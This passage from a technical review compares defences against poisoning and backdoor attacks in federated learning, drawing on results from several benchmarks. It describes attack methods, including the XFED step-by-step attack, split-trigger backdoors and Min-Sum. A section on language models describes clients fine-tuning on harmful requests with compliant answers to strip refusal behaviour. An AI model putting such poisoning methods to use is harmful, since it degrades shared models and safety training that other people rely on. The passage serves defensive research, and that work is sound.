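In the first test, clients held evenly split images from Fashion-MNIST, and attackers tried to make the model label marked sandals as sneakers. The backdoor worked 100% of the time under FedAvg, the median and FoolsGold, but never under the sign vote. Accuracy with the sign vote was 92.9%, 0.6 points below that of a model that nobody attacked.

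The rule reduced accuracy more on non-IID data, where each of the 3,383 clients held one person's handwriting. The backdoor's success fell from 99.3% to 3.4%, but accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 98.6% without an attack. The rule also slows training, because it reverses steps on which honest clients disagree. Ozdayi and colleagues found that a server can train normally, switch the rule on near the end, and still remove a backdoor.

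The vote ignores the size of each update. If nine clients propose +1 for a parameter and one attacker proposes −1,000, the sum of the signs is 8 and the vote passes. But the average is −99.1, so the model takes a large step in the attacker's direction. The server must therefore also limit the length of updates. Ozdayi and colleagues show that the two measures work together.

### Comparing a client with its past

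Another option is to compare each client with its own past updates. *KeTS* (2025) computes the cosine similarity between a client's update and the one it sent in the previous round. If the similarity is negative, the client's trust score becomes 0. Otherwise, the penalty grows as the two updates differ more in direction and distance. This assumes that an honest client's updates should keep pointing roughly the same way, because it keeps training on the same data. A client that starts attacking halfway through training therefore stands out, but one that has poisoned every update since the first round looks consistent.

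*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a rule that adjusts clients' reputations based on the model's error, without comparing their updates. If the error rises by more than a set factor after a round, every client that took part loses reputation. After a successful round, the participants regain a little. Honest clients that share a round with an attacker also lose reputation, but they should recover over later rounds. A backdoor that leaves the error on ordinary inputs unchanged would not trigger a penalty.

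### Rules from 2026

The newest rules look for honest behaviour in the largest group of similar clients, without clean data.

Bouchiha and Blanc designed theirs for crowdsourced training, in which workers come and go and earn rewards for their updates. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), the server first replaces each worker's update with a weighted average of that update and its k nearest neighbours. This smooths out harmless differences between honest workers. Each update j in the group has the weight:

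wⱼ = (1 − γ) / (k + 1) + γ · Lⱼ / ΣL

Lⱼ is worker j's reputation and ΣL is the total reputation in the group. The server starts with γ close to 0, which gives a plain average, and then raises it so that reputation counts for more. Next it runs Multi-Krum on the smoothed updates. Workers gain reputation when Multi-Krum keeps their updates and when those updates lie close to the others.

The rule was tested with 20 workers, six of them malicious, on both IID and non-IID data. It caught 96% to 99% of the malicious updates during two kinds of backdoor attack, but also rejected 22% to 26% of the honest ones. The same neighbour averaging without reputation did about as well, so reputation added little to detection. Bouchiha and Blanc also show honest workers ending with reputations around 0.8 and malicious ones around 0.1, but these figures come from a simulation that used the measured detection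 rates. With 100 workers, the share of malicious updates caught fell to 86%.

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which loses some detail. CRAFT uses this loss as a signal of poisoning. Shome and Eiers suggest in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) that an invented update may lose different details from one produced by real training, even if its length and direction look normal.

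The server decompresses each update, puts all of them on a common scale, and compresses them again itself, so that clients cannot lie about the result. It then records five numbers for each client:

- how large the compression error is relative to the update
- how much the direction changed
- the mean squared error
- the change in the share of values near zero
- how much smaller the data became

These five numbers place each client at a point in a five-dimensional space. The server finds the client with the smallest surrounding ball that contains more than half of all clients, and measures every client's distance d from it as a multiple of the ball's radius. The trust weight is:

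a = 1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

A client halfway to the edge of the ball has a weight of 0.5, and one at the edge has 0.06. Some honest clients are likely to lose nearly all their influence, because the ball contains only a bare majority. The server uses the weights in a coordinate-wise median.

Shome and Eiers tested CRAFT with 25 clients, nine of them malicious, on three datasets with six untargeted attacks. It had the best accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the rest. They limit their claims to federations with an honest majority and, mainly, IID data, and their threat model excludes backdoors. They concede that a weak attack changes the five numbers only slightly, but argue that such an attack would do little damage.

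The PoCQ system works without a central server. Small committees of clients compare each update with others they already hold, using the size of the changes in each layer and the overall direction. They publish the numbers behind each vote so anyone can check them. A client with unusual statistics is only suspended temporarily, since it may be honest, and permanent removal requires proof of misconduct. In tests on non-IID medical images with five poisoning attacks, Abed and colleagues report that PoCQ's detection precision was 49% higher, in relative terms, than that of the better of two earlier systems without a central server. They did not compare its detection with FLTrust's.

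### The main rules side by side

Few of these papers report an attack that defeated their own rule, so some entries in the last column of this table are derived from the formulas instead.

| Rule | What the server compares a client with | Extra data needed | Honest majority needed | Handles worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FoolsGold | Its most similar fellow client | None | No | A lone attacker, or sybils that add cancelling noise |
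| CONTRA | Its k most similar fellow clients | None | No, though tests stopped at half | A lone attacker, or fewer sybils than k |
| FLTrust | The server's own update | About 100 clean examples | No | Any attack when the clean examples are skewed or poisoned |
| Residual-based reweighting | A line through all clients' values, for each parameter | None | Yes | Large changes to a few parameters |
| Robust learning rate | The clients' vote on the sign of each parameter | None | Yes | Very long updates, unless the server limits length |
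| Bouchiha and Blanc's rule | Its nearest neighbours, weighted by reputation | None | Yes | Backdoor attackers among many workers |
| CRAFT | The majority's response to compression | None | Yes | Weak attacks, and possibly backdoors |

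## How do these defences fare in independent tests?

Independent researchers mostly get worse results with FoolsGold than Fung and colleagues, who designed it. In the largest benchmark, FoolsGold made targeted attacks less successful, but the model it produced was right only half the time. It worked well against coordinated groups of fake clients, which is close to what it was designed for, but badly against noise, backdoors and attackers who work independently. FLTrust did better in most of these tests, though its performance collapsed in one where the server's clean data came from another dataset.

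### Fifteen attacks against seventeen defences

Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and four colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences for *SoK*, the 2025 benchmark, using its accompanying software framework, FLPoison. The tests covered 2,040 settings in total. They trained a small network on MNIST and a much deeper one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They tested each network on IID and non-IID data, with either short local training or local training five times as long. In the runs with longer training, four of the 20 clients were attackers.

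In the non-IID runs, each client's mix of classes came from a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to generate random shares. Its parameter was 0.5, and smaller values give more lopsided shares. Clients held very different mixes, but several clients usually shared each class, so honest updates overlapped more than in Fung and colleagues' main tests, where each client had a class to itself.

Eight of the attacks are untargeted and the other seven are targeted, including six backdoors. The table shows averages over the attacks, both data splits and both training lengths.

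| | MNIST accuracy, untargeted attacks | MNIST accuracy, targeted attacks | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 accuracy, untargeted attacks | CIFAR-10 accuracy, targeted attacks | CIFAR-10 attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 62% | 90% | 77% | 57% | 64% | 58% |
| FoolsGold | 70% | 50% | 48% | – | – | – |
| FLTrust | 92% | 94% | 19% | 72% | 71% | 46% |
| Multi-Krum | 57% | 93% | 33% | 65% | 68% | 9% |
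| DnC | 83% | 87% | 53% | 70% | 70% | 18% |
| FLAME | 77% | 95% | 22% | 67% | 68% | 18% |

DnC finds the direction in which the clients' updates vary most and drops the clients whose updates lie farthest along it. FLAME groups updates by cosine similarity, keeps the main group, shortens long updates to the median length and adds a little noise.

FoolsGold beat the plain mean by 8 points against untargeted attacks, which Fung and colleagues never claimed it would stop. Against targeted attacks, it lowered the success rate by almost 30 points, but the model's accuracy was 40 points lower than with no defence. Only one of the 17 defences left the model less accurate than FoolsGold did.

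FoolsGold did much better on non-IID data than on IID data, a gap that is not visible in the averages. With short local training, targeted attacks got past it 58% of the time on IID data and 22% of the time on non-IID data. With longer training, the rates were 76% and 36%. This pattern is expected of a method that looks for similarity between client updates. But part of the improvement comes from low model accuracy, which was only 25% in the non-IID runs with longer training. A model that misclassifies most images will often miss the attacker's chosen label too.

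Longer local training reduced FoolsGold's accuracy on both kinds of data, possibly because the randomness of small batches partly cancels over many steps, so honest clients with similar data send more similar updates. FoolsGold has no CIFAR-10 results because its runs ended in errors, which the FLPoison team attributes to settings that do not adapt to the dataset.

FLTrust was the best rule against untargeted attacks on both datasets. It was much weaker against backdoors on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate was 46% with FLTrust and 9% with Multi-Krum. The attackers usually poisoned only 20 of the 64 images in a batch, so their updates came mostly from ordinary training and could still point in broadly the same direction as the server's.

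The FLPoison team also tested Krum, FLTrust, DnC and FLAME on MNIST while raising the share of attackers from 10% to 48%. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Under targeted attacks, FLTrust and DnC deteriorated the most. This test did not include FoolsGold, and no run had a majority of attackers, so the benchmark doesn't show whether FoolsGold needs the honest majority that *SoK* lists among its conditions. The benchmark also leaves out the case where FoolsGold has its clearest advantage over the median or Krum.

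Some very simple attacks were among the strongest. Averaged over all the defences, random noise cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 50%. The Fang attack, which searches for a harmful update that Krum will select, is much more elaborate but reduced accuracy by the same amount. The free-rider tests showed that noise is a particular problem for FoolsGold.

Another of the 15, the mimic attack, did little harm on average, but FoolsGold's formula seems unusually vulnerable to it. Each attacker copies the update of one honest client. The copies and the original have a similarity of 1, so pardoning cannot separate them, and the server would give the honest client a weight of zero along with the copies. *SoK* does not report FoolsGold's result for this attack separately, but in theory an attacker who can see one client's updates could remove that client's influence on the model.

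### Noise and backdoors in ATR-Bench

Ashraf, Peerzada and colleagues (2025) also tested FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 in *ATR-Bench*, so the errors in FLPoison do not mean that the method cannot run on that dataset. Their clients trained with FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps each client's model close to the shared one. They divided the data among clients using a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5 or 0.3, and apparently 20% or 40% of the clients were attackers.

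In pair flipping, attackers relabel each class as one other class, and in symmetric flipping they spread the wrong labels over all the classes. In Min-Sum, they agree on an update that pushes against the honest average but keeps its total distance from the honest updates within the normal range. The table shows accuracy for the 0.5 split. With no attack, accuracy was 67.2% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on MNIST.

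| Attack | Share of attackers | FoolsGold, CIFAR-10 | DnC, CIFAR-10 | FoolsGold, MNIST | DnC, MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair flipping | 20% | 60.1% | 62.7% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| | 40% | 56.8% | 58.4% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Symmetric flipping | 20% | 61.4% | 62.6% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| | 40% | 59.3% | 58.1% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Random noise | 20% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| | 40% | 32.9% | 57.0% | 37.6% | 99.0% |
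| Min-Sum | 20% | 52.3% | 61.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| | 40% | 10.0% | 55.5% | 16.9% | 99.2% |

FoolsGold was close to DnC against wrong labels but far behind it against noise and Min-Sum once 40% of the clients were attacking. With 40% of clients sending noise, FoolsGold's accuracy on MNIST rose from 38% with the 0.5 split to 79% with the more uneven 0.3 split. It also rose on Fashion-MNIST, from 36% to 84%, and on USPS, another set of digits, but not on CIFAR-10. This fits the earlier argument that noise does the most harm when honest clients resemble one another.

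The collapse under Min-Sum is harder to explain, because the attackers all send identical or nearly identical updates, and FoolsGold should give them a weight of zero. Either the attackers' updates differed more than usual or the code does not follow the formula.

Backdoors with an added trigger succeeded 92% of the time against FoolsGold on MNIST and 63% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 23% against DnC. A semantic backdoor, in which an ordinary feature of the image serves as the trigger, succeeded 13% of the time on CIFAR-10 against both defences, so the attack was probably weak to begin with.

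In this benchmark, FLTrust's accuracy on MNIST under random noise was 11.35%, exactly what a model would get by labelling every test image a 1. The server's clean examples came from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, while the clients held handwritten digits. Cao and colleagues had already shown that FLTrust fails when the clean data misrepresent the clients' data, so this result reflects the choice of clean data more than the rule itself.

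Under symmetric flipping on MNIST, accuracy also rose when the share of attackers doubled, from 11% to 70% for FLTrust and from 10% to 92% for Multi-Krum. No defence should do better against more attackers, so unstable training seems a likelier cause of these results than the attack.

### Attackers who do not coordinate

Coordinated attackers give FoolsGold similar updates to find. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, designed an attack without any coordination. They had in mind malware that infects many phones and then works separately on each one. The attacker does not know which defence the server uses and sees no other client's update. On each infected device it takes these steps:

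1. It trains on the device's own data, as an honest client would, to get an honest result φ.
2. It looks at how much each parameter of the shared model has changed between past rounds. It takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. The length of the resulting vector is μ.
3. It sends φ − μ · φ / ‖φ‖.

In the third step, the attacker pushes against its own honest result by about as much as the shared model normally moves in a round. This is enough to do damage but should look ordinary to a server that checks for unusual distances.

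Mouri and colleagues compared this with older attacks on six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious and mostly IID data. In one of the older attacks, MPAF, a single adversary registers and controls fake clients, so it is effectively a sybil attack. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost.

| | XFED, MNIST | Min-Sum, MNIST | MPAF, MNIST | XFED, CIFAR-10 | Min-Sum, CIFAR-10 | MPAF, CIFAR-10 |
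| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 81 | 9 | 85 | 77 | 24 | 77 |
| FoolsGold | 36 | 4 | 4 | 54 | 13 | 52 |
| FLTrust | 7 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Multi-Krum | 13 | 10 | 6 | 22 | 18 | 6 |

The MPAF results are the best independent evidence for FoolsGold. In seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, FoolsGold lost less than 10 points to this attack, while FedAvg lost between 65 and 90. The exception, on CIFAR-10, was serious. Against PoisonedFL, another attack with fake clients, FoolsGold lost at most 11 points in any combination.

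Under XFED, FoolsGold lost about 10 points or less in five of the eight combinations, but between 36 and 56 in the other three. Mouri and colleagues raised the share of attackers on MNIST from 1% to 30% and found FoolsGold weak against a few, stronger against more, and weak again at the highest shares, so they call it unreliable. The first half of this pattern fits FoolsGold's known weakness against lone attackers, but nothing in the formula obviously predicts the drop at the highest shares.

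The XFED paper is ambiguous about what φ means, which affects how similar its attackers look. If φ is the client's change to the model, each attacker sends a shortened or reversed version of its own honest update, and two attackers look no more alike than two honest clients do. But the supplement defines φ as the client's whole model, which would mean that every attacker pushes the parameters towards zero. Since all attackers start from the same shared model, they would push in nearly the same direction without exchanging anything, and FoolsGold should detect them more easily.

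Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust if the server can collect clean data, although its accuracy on a dataset of shopping records fell from 74% to 62% when they made the clean examples more lopsided. If clean data are not available, they suggest Multi-Krum, as long as fewer than a fifth of the clients are malicious.

### Splitting the trigger

Attackers who do cooperate can also try to look different from one another. In a distributed backdoor, they divide the trigger among themselves. If the trigger is four short bars, four attackers each add one bar to some of their training images and label those images with the same target class. No client trains on the whole pattern, but the finished model responds to it. Because the attackers train on different images, their updates should be less alike. Xie, Huang and colleagues introduced the attack in 2020 and reported that it evaded FoolsGold.

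Their comparison set four attackers with one piece of the trigger each against a single attacker with the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, a different work from the benchmark above, point out that this changes both the trigger and the number of poisoned updates, since four attackers send four times as many. Among 19 studies of coordinated backdoors, they found none that compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers using the whole one.

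They ran that comparison themselves, in 875 training runs. In the main experiment, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round, and up to four of the 100 were attackers. The attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. Going from one attacker to four, each using the whole trigger, raised the attack success rate in every run they compared. Across all their experiments, some with 14 attackers, the average gain from adding attackers ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

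They also rebuilt the original staged attack, in which the attackers strike one after another with enlarged updates. After 100 honest rounds, the remaining attack success rate was 8.5 points higher for four attackers who each used one piece of the trigger than for a single attacker who struck once, as Xie, Huang and colleagues had reported. But for four attackers who each used the whole trigger, it was 22.8 points higher than for that single attacker. One attacker who struck four times came within 6.1 points of the four who used the whole trigger.

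Splitting the trigger among the attackers did not help them get past the aggregation rules that Lian and colleagues tested, either. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 9.4% with the whole trigger and 3.0% with the split one under Multi-Krum, 20.6% and 6.6% under FLTrust, and 27.7% and 8.8% under FLAME. In the FLPoison tests, the ordinary backdoor attack, in which every attacker uses the whole trigger, also succeeded more often than the distributed one. Averaged over all the defences, the ordinary attack succeeded 73% of the time on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10, compared with 40% and 63% for the distributed attack.

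Lian and colleagues did not test FoolsGold, so it remains unclear whether splitting the trigger among attackers helps against it. Splitting ought to matter most for FoolsGold, since no other rule on their list penalises attackers for resembling one another. But it may matter less in deep networks, where FoolsGold compares only the last layer and all the attackers push that layer towards the same target class, whichever piece of the trigger they hold. Five later attack papers tested their own distributed backdoors against FoolsGold, but did not compare them with an equal number of attackers using the whole trigger.

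The position of the pieces mattered. Xie, Huang and colleagues placed the bars close together, and in that layout splitting the trigger gave no lasting advantage on CIFAR-10. When Lian and colleagues moved the pieces to the four corners of the image, the split trigger did better than the whole one in every run, by an average of 16.6 points after the 100 honest rounds. They tested the aggregation rules only on the compact layout.

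They also found that if a model is trained on separate pieces of the trigger, the backdoor can activate without all of them. At the median, the best single piece worked 86% as often as the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. None of 15 papers that used the distributed backdoor to test attacks or defences checked whether single pieces still worked, so a defence could pass such a test while a working backdoor remained in the model.

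### Language models

Federated learning can also fine-tune language models. In instruction tuning, a model learns from pairs of instructions and good answers, some of which teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when some clients train on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Such data are easy to get, because some public safety datasets include harmful answers alongside good ones, and an attacker can generate more with another language model.

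The attack lowered the model's safety score by as much as 70%. Ye and colleagues tried six existing defences, and none raised the score by more than 4 percentage points. They name FoolsGold, Krum, the median and DnC among the methods that cannot detect the attack. Their explanation is that an honest client trains the model to answer ordinary requests fully and directly, while a malicious client trains it to answer harmful requests in the same way. Both kinds of training change the parameters similarly, so a server that only compares updates has little basis for telling them apart.

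This case is especially hard for FoolsGold because, if malicious clients look like the honest majority, no group of clients stands out as too similar, and rescaling should leave nearly everyone with full weight. FLTrust might do better if the server's clean examples included refusals, but it would then tend to favour clients whose data also included refusals over clients with ordinary data.

Ye and colleagues had more success repairing the model than judging the clients. After combining the updates, the server fine-tunes the model for a few steps on a mixture of ordinary instructions with helpful answers and harmful instructions with refusals. These examples can come from an existing dataset, another language model or the model under repair. In the last two cases, the server adds a safety reminder to each harmful instruction when it asks for the answer. The repair raised the safety score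 by up to 69 points, in some cases matching or exceeding the score of a model that had not been attacked. The server does not need to know which clients were malicious.

Repair works less well when the server's operator does not know what to fix. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean images did not remove the backdoors from Lian and colleagues' image models. Neural Cleanse, which first tries to reconstruct the trigger, cut attack success to between 12% and 58%, but the models lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy on clean images.

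### Why the tests disagree

FoolsGold's results on MNIST alone range from near-perfect to useless.

| Test | Clients' data | Attack | Attackers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fung and colleagues | One digit each | Label-flipping | 5 of 15 clients | 91% |
| Xu and Lyu | Evenly split | Label-flipping | 2 of 12 clients | About 10% |
| Ashraf and colleagues | Uneven mixes | Pair flipping | Apparently 20% | 97% |
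| *SoK*, longer local training | Evenly split | Average of seven targeted attacks | 4 of 20 clients | 43% |
| Mouri and colleagues | Evenly split | XFED | 20% | 59% |

Evenly split data are hard for FoolsGold, but that explains only part of this result. Mouri and colleagues also used evenly split MNIST, and FoolsGold reached 94.8% accuracy without an attack, almost the same as FedAvg. Two label-flippers should not be able to reduce that to 10%.

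Differences in code probably explain a good part of the rest. Fung and colleagues' description of FoolsGold leaves several choices open. Their version adds the weighted updates together, and a learning rate that works when the updates are averaged can ruin training when they are added.

Small errors can also affect test results. Lian and colleagues found that their first program passed batch-normalisation statistics through the defences along with the parameters. These statistics are running averages of a network's internal signals, and defences should not reweight or clip them as if they were learned. The mistake broke all their defended runs on CIFAR-10, which they had to repeat. Ashraf and colleagues report the same MNIST accuracy for FoolsGold, to two decimal places, under pair flipping and Min-Sum, for the 0.3 split and the larger share of attackers. This looks like a copying error,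 since Min-Sum ruined FoolsGold nearly everywhere else at that share.

The ranking of defences can reverse between datasets. Under targeted attacks in FLPoison, FLTrust had a lower attack success rate than Multi-Krum on MNIST (19% to 33%), but Multi-Krum had a much lower rate on CIFAR-10 (9% to 46%), which consists of photographs. Testing only on MNIST, as many papers in the review by Khan and colleagues did, would therefore have favoured the worse of these two defences for photographs.

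Khan and colleagues looked for such problems at each stage of an experiment, from choosing and splitting the dataset to choosing the attack and measuring success. They stress that the stages depend on one another. The usual assumption that 20% of clients are malicious is reasonable for ten hospitals but much less so for a million phones, where an attacker would need to control 200,000 devices, as Mouri and colleagues note. Fake accounts are cheaper than stolen phones, so sybils could still plausibly make up a large share of clients if the server does not check who is joining.

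Results also depend on how recent the attacks are. FLPoison recommends FLAME as a comparison for new defences against untargeted attacks, and FLAME did fairly well in its tests. Against XFED, a later attack, FLAME lost 79 points of accuracy on MNIST, almost as many as FedAvg.

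## What do honest clients lose in accuracy and fair treatment?

Defences that weight clients can wrongly penalise honest clients in two opposite ways. Rules that penalise similarity, such as FoolsGold and CONTRA, reduce the weight of honest clients whose data are similar. Rules that penalise distance from the majority, such as Krum, the median and CRAFT, reduce the weight of honest clients whose data are unusual. Both errors harm the shared model as well as the penalised client.

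### Two honest clients that look alike

FoolsGold can go wrong with only three clients, all honest. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.97 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.90 to C. With κ = 1, the steps are:

| Step | A and B | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest similarity | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Highest similarity after pardoning | 0.97 | 0.835 |
| One minus that | 0.03 | 0.165 |
| After rescaling | 0.18 | 1 |
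| After the logit step | −1.00 | infinite |
| Final weight | 0 | 1 |

All three clients' updates would move the model in nearly the same direction, but the server uses only C's. If each client holds a third of the data, two thirds of it goes unused.

Small differences in similarity decide the outcome. All three clients would keep full weight if C's similarity to the other two were above about 0.961, but A and B get no weight if it is 0.945 or below. The weights also don't depend on whether C is honest, so if A and B were honest and C were training on wrong labels, C would get sole control of the model.

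### Why no single threshold works

A server could instead flag every client whose highest similarity to another client exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose that honest clients with one digit each reach at most 0.2, while sybils reach 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. If the honest clients held evenly split data, their similarity might reach 0.9, and the same threshold would flag all of them. Raising it to 0.95 would avoid this, but it would miss the sybils in the first federation. The server cannot see the clients' data, so it does not know which case applies.

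FoolsGold's rescaling step compares each client with the most distinctive one instead of using a fixed threshold. This protects a federation whose clients are all equally similar, but it does not protect A and B.

Fung and colleagues' argument that training converges also depends on honest clients being dissimilar. For each client, they consider the change that would take the starting model to the best model for that client's own data. These changes must differ enough between honest clients for all of them to keep full weight, which at κ = 1 means a similarity of at most 0.38. If the data are evenly split, the clients' best models are nearly the same, so the condition fails.

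Rules that reject updates for being too different from the rest can exclude honest clients with unusual data. In PoCQ, which has no central server, a committee member rejects an update if its cosine similarity to the median of the updates it holds is below −0.1. Abed and colleagues set the limit just below zero so that honest clients with unrelated data would pass. They then tested the LIE ("a little is enough") attack, in which attackers send the average honest update plus a small shift. On non-IID data, the malicious updates had an average similarity of 0.692 to the reference, compared with 0.226 for honest ones, so a limit high enough to reject the typical attacker would also have rejected the typical honest client.

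PoCQ rejected none of the LIE updates in that test. FoolsGold might have caught them, because LIE attackers can all send the same vector. The failure did little harm, since even the undefended model lost only about half a point of accuracy with four attackers among 20 clients.

### Conflicting results on evenly split data

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on clients with similar data. Their experiments had ten honest clients and five sybils that relabelled 0s as 1s. They varied the honest clients' data in five steps, from a single class each to an even mix of all classes. The sybils' data also varied in five steps, from only relabelled 0s to an even mix with a tenth of the examples relabelled. This gave 25 combinations, which they tested on both MNIST and the face dataset VGGFace2.

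Fung and colleagues report that the attack success rate stayed below 1% throughout, although one VGGFace2 cell in their figure reads 1.2%. The figure does not show the models' accuracy.

Xu and Lyu, who designed RFFL, got very different results when they split MNIST evenly among ten honest clients and added two or eleven clients that labelled 1s as 7s. The accuracy below is for the best client's model.

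| | Accuracy, 2 attackers | Attack success | Accuracy on 1s | Accuracy, 11 attackers | Attack success | Accuracy on 1s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 90.9% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| FoolsGold | 9.8% | 0% | 0% | 19.2% | 0% | 55.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 95.6% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.8% |
| SignSGD | 9.1% | 41.9% | 18.8% | 9.1% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 8.2% | 0% | 72.3% |
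| RFFL | 93.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 93.5% | 0% | 99.1% |

SignSGD is a rule in which clients send only the direction of each change, up or down.

FedAvg needed no defence against two attackers, because ten honest clients all held genuine 1s and outweighed them. The attackers therefore did not cause FoolsGold's 87-point loss in accuracy. In MNIST's test set, 9.8% of the images are 0s, so FoolsGold's model probably labelled every image a 0. Such a model never mistakes a 1 for a 7, so it would have had a perfect score in Fung and colleagues' figure.

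The two results therefore do not contradict each other on attack success. They leave open how accurate FoolsGold's models are when clients hold similar data, and Xu and Lyu's number is weak evidence on that. Several of their baselines look broken:

- The median's 0.3% is far below the 10% or so that a model gets by guessing. Its best result in any of their tests was 93%, when eleven of 21 clients reversed their updates and multiplied them by 100. A working median would have followed that majority in the wrong direction. The likeliest explanation is that the code applied the median's result backwards.
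- SignSGD scored 9.1% with two attackers and with eleven, and got the same share of 1s right both times, as if the model had never trained.
- Xu and Lyu write that they adapted FoolsGold for the comparison but do not describe how.

Their version of FoolsGold worked in some settings. When honest clients held different amounts of data, it reached 93% accuracy against two attackers who reversed and enlarged their updates, and 78% to 88% against two who randomised the signs. Against label-flippers it still scored 9.8%.

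The independent tests provide better evidence. In the XFED experiments, FoolsGold reached 94.8% accuracy on evenly split MNIST with no attackers. In *SoK*, it averaged 43% under targeted attacks on evenly split data with longer local training. The rescaling step could explain both results, because honest clients that are about equally similar to one another keep their weight until an unusual client, here an attacker, joins them. The weights that honest clients received would test this explanation directly, but neither Fung and colleagues nor Xu and Lyu report them.

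### Accuracy when nobody attacks

The clearest way to measure what honest clients lose to a defence is to run it without attackers. Abed and colleagues did this with 20 clients on PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images in nine classes. They compared PoCQ with standard aggregation rules and two earlier systems that have no central server. In VBFL, other clients retrain each update on their own data and vote on the change in accuracy. LBFL uses a committee and also counts how much data and training each client reports.

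| | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, non-IID | Honest updates excluded, IID | Honest updates excluded, non-IID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 78.8% | 77.6% | – | – |
| Trimmed mean | 78.9% | 76.9% | – | – |
| Median | 78.5% | 76.2% | – | – |
| Krum | 69.5% | 45.5% | – | – |
| PoCQ | 78.8% | 77.6% | 0% | 0.5% |
| VBFL | 78.5% | 76.9% | 40% | 10% |
| LBFL | 78.4% | 71.0% | 50% | 81% |

Krum lost 32 points of accuracy on non-IID data because it keeps only one client's update per round, and no client had a representative mix of tissue. The median lost only 1.4 points, but its loss depends on the task. In FLTrust's CIFAR-10 tests, the median raised the error from 16% to 25% with no attack.

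A system can reject many honest updates with little loss of accuracy. VBFL excluded 40% of honest updates on IID data and lost less than half a point of accuracy, since the remaining clients held the same kind of images. The rejections would still matter to a client that loses payment or standing when its update is excluded. The non-IID figures for VBFL and LBFL also make both systems look better than they would under stricter settings, because Abed and colleagues loosened the settings as far as they could while training still worked.

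Attackers can raise the false positive rate if their own updates become the reference for judging others. Abed and colleagues tested PoCQ with increasing numbers of attackers who reverse their updates. With eight attackers among 20 clients, PoCQ excluded 11% of honest updates and accuracy was 77.6%. With ten, it excluded 96% of honest updates and accuracy fell to 13.2%.

Shome and Eiers report that, without an attack, CRAFT closely tracks the plain mean on three datasets with IID data. They tested uneven data only under attack, and mainly report how much weight the attackers kept. That share stayed below 2%, compared with 36% under a plain mean. Like Fung and colleagues' figure, it does not show how the remaining weight was divided among honest clients.

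### Clients with rare data

Suppose one hospital in a federation holds all the examples of a condition that makes up 2% of the test images. A defence that always discards that hospital's updates would lower overall accuracy by at most two points, but the model might never recognise the condition. The median can have this effect without anyone deciding to exclude the hospital. If nine clients propose changes near zero for a parameter and the tenth proposes 1, the median is near zero in every round, whereas the plain mean would move the parameter by about 0.1 each time.

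*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that robustness defences are "not neutral" and warns against punishing honest clients that do not conform. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, a survey by Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), traces the problem to honest updates, which vary widely even without an attacker when clients' data differ a lot.

The conflict also affects methods designed for fairness, meaning that the shared model should work about as well for clients with rare data as for everyone else. Many of these methods give more weight to clients on whose data the model has a high error. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is risky. The model has a high error on rare data because it has seen too little of them, but also on data with wrong labels. A method that favours high-error clients therefore gives more weight to mislabelled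 data as well as rare data, and a defence that distrusts those clients suppresses both.

Wu and colleagues tracked client weights on a set of brain scans. A fair method gave extra weight to clients with rare data and to clients with wrong labels. Adding a defence against wrong labels reduced the weight of the mislabelled clients, but also that of the clients with rare data.

In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured how well a detector of network attacks handles rare classes. They trained it with ten clients and the coordinate-wise median, then divided the detection rate of the worst-detected attack type by that of the best-detected one, so 1 would mean equal treatment. The ratio was 0.75 without privacy noise or poisoning. With strong differential privacy, it fell to about 0.2, and the detector caught only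 20% of computer worms.

This is weak evidence against the median. The ratio was fairly high until Tory and colleagues added noise, and they regard the noise as the main cause of the drop. They did not report the ratio for a plain average, so how much of the harm the median caused is unknown. The 20% figure is also based on only five worm examples. Because every client held the same mix of data, the experiment measured harm to rare classes but not to unusual clients, who would probably have fared worse.

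An honest client that a defence expels also loses access to the shared model. Xu and Lyu's results on MNIST suggest how much accuracy it could lose. With the data split evenly among ten clients, clients training alone averaged 91% accuracy, compared with 96% for clients in RFFL. When clients held different numbers of digit classes, the averages were 53% and 73%. Expulsion is therefore likely to hurt a client most when its data are lopsided, which is also when a distance-based rule is most likely to flag it.

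### Remedies and what they give up

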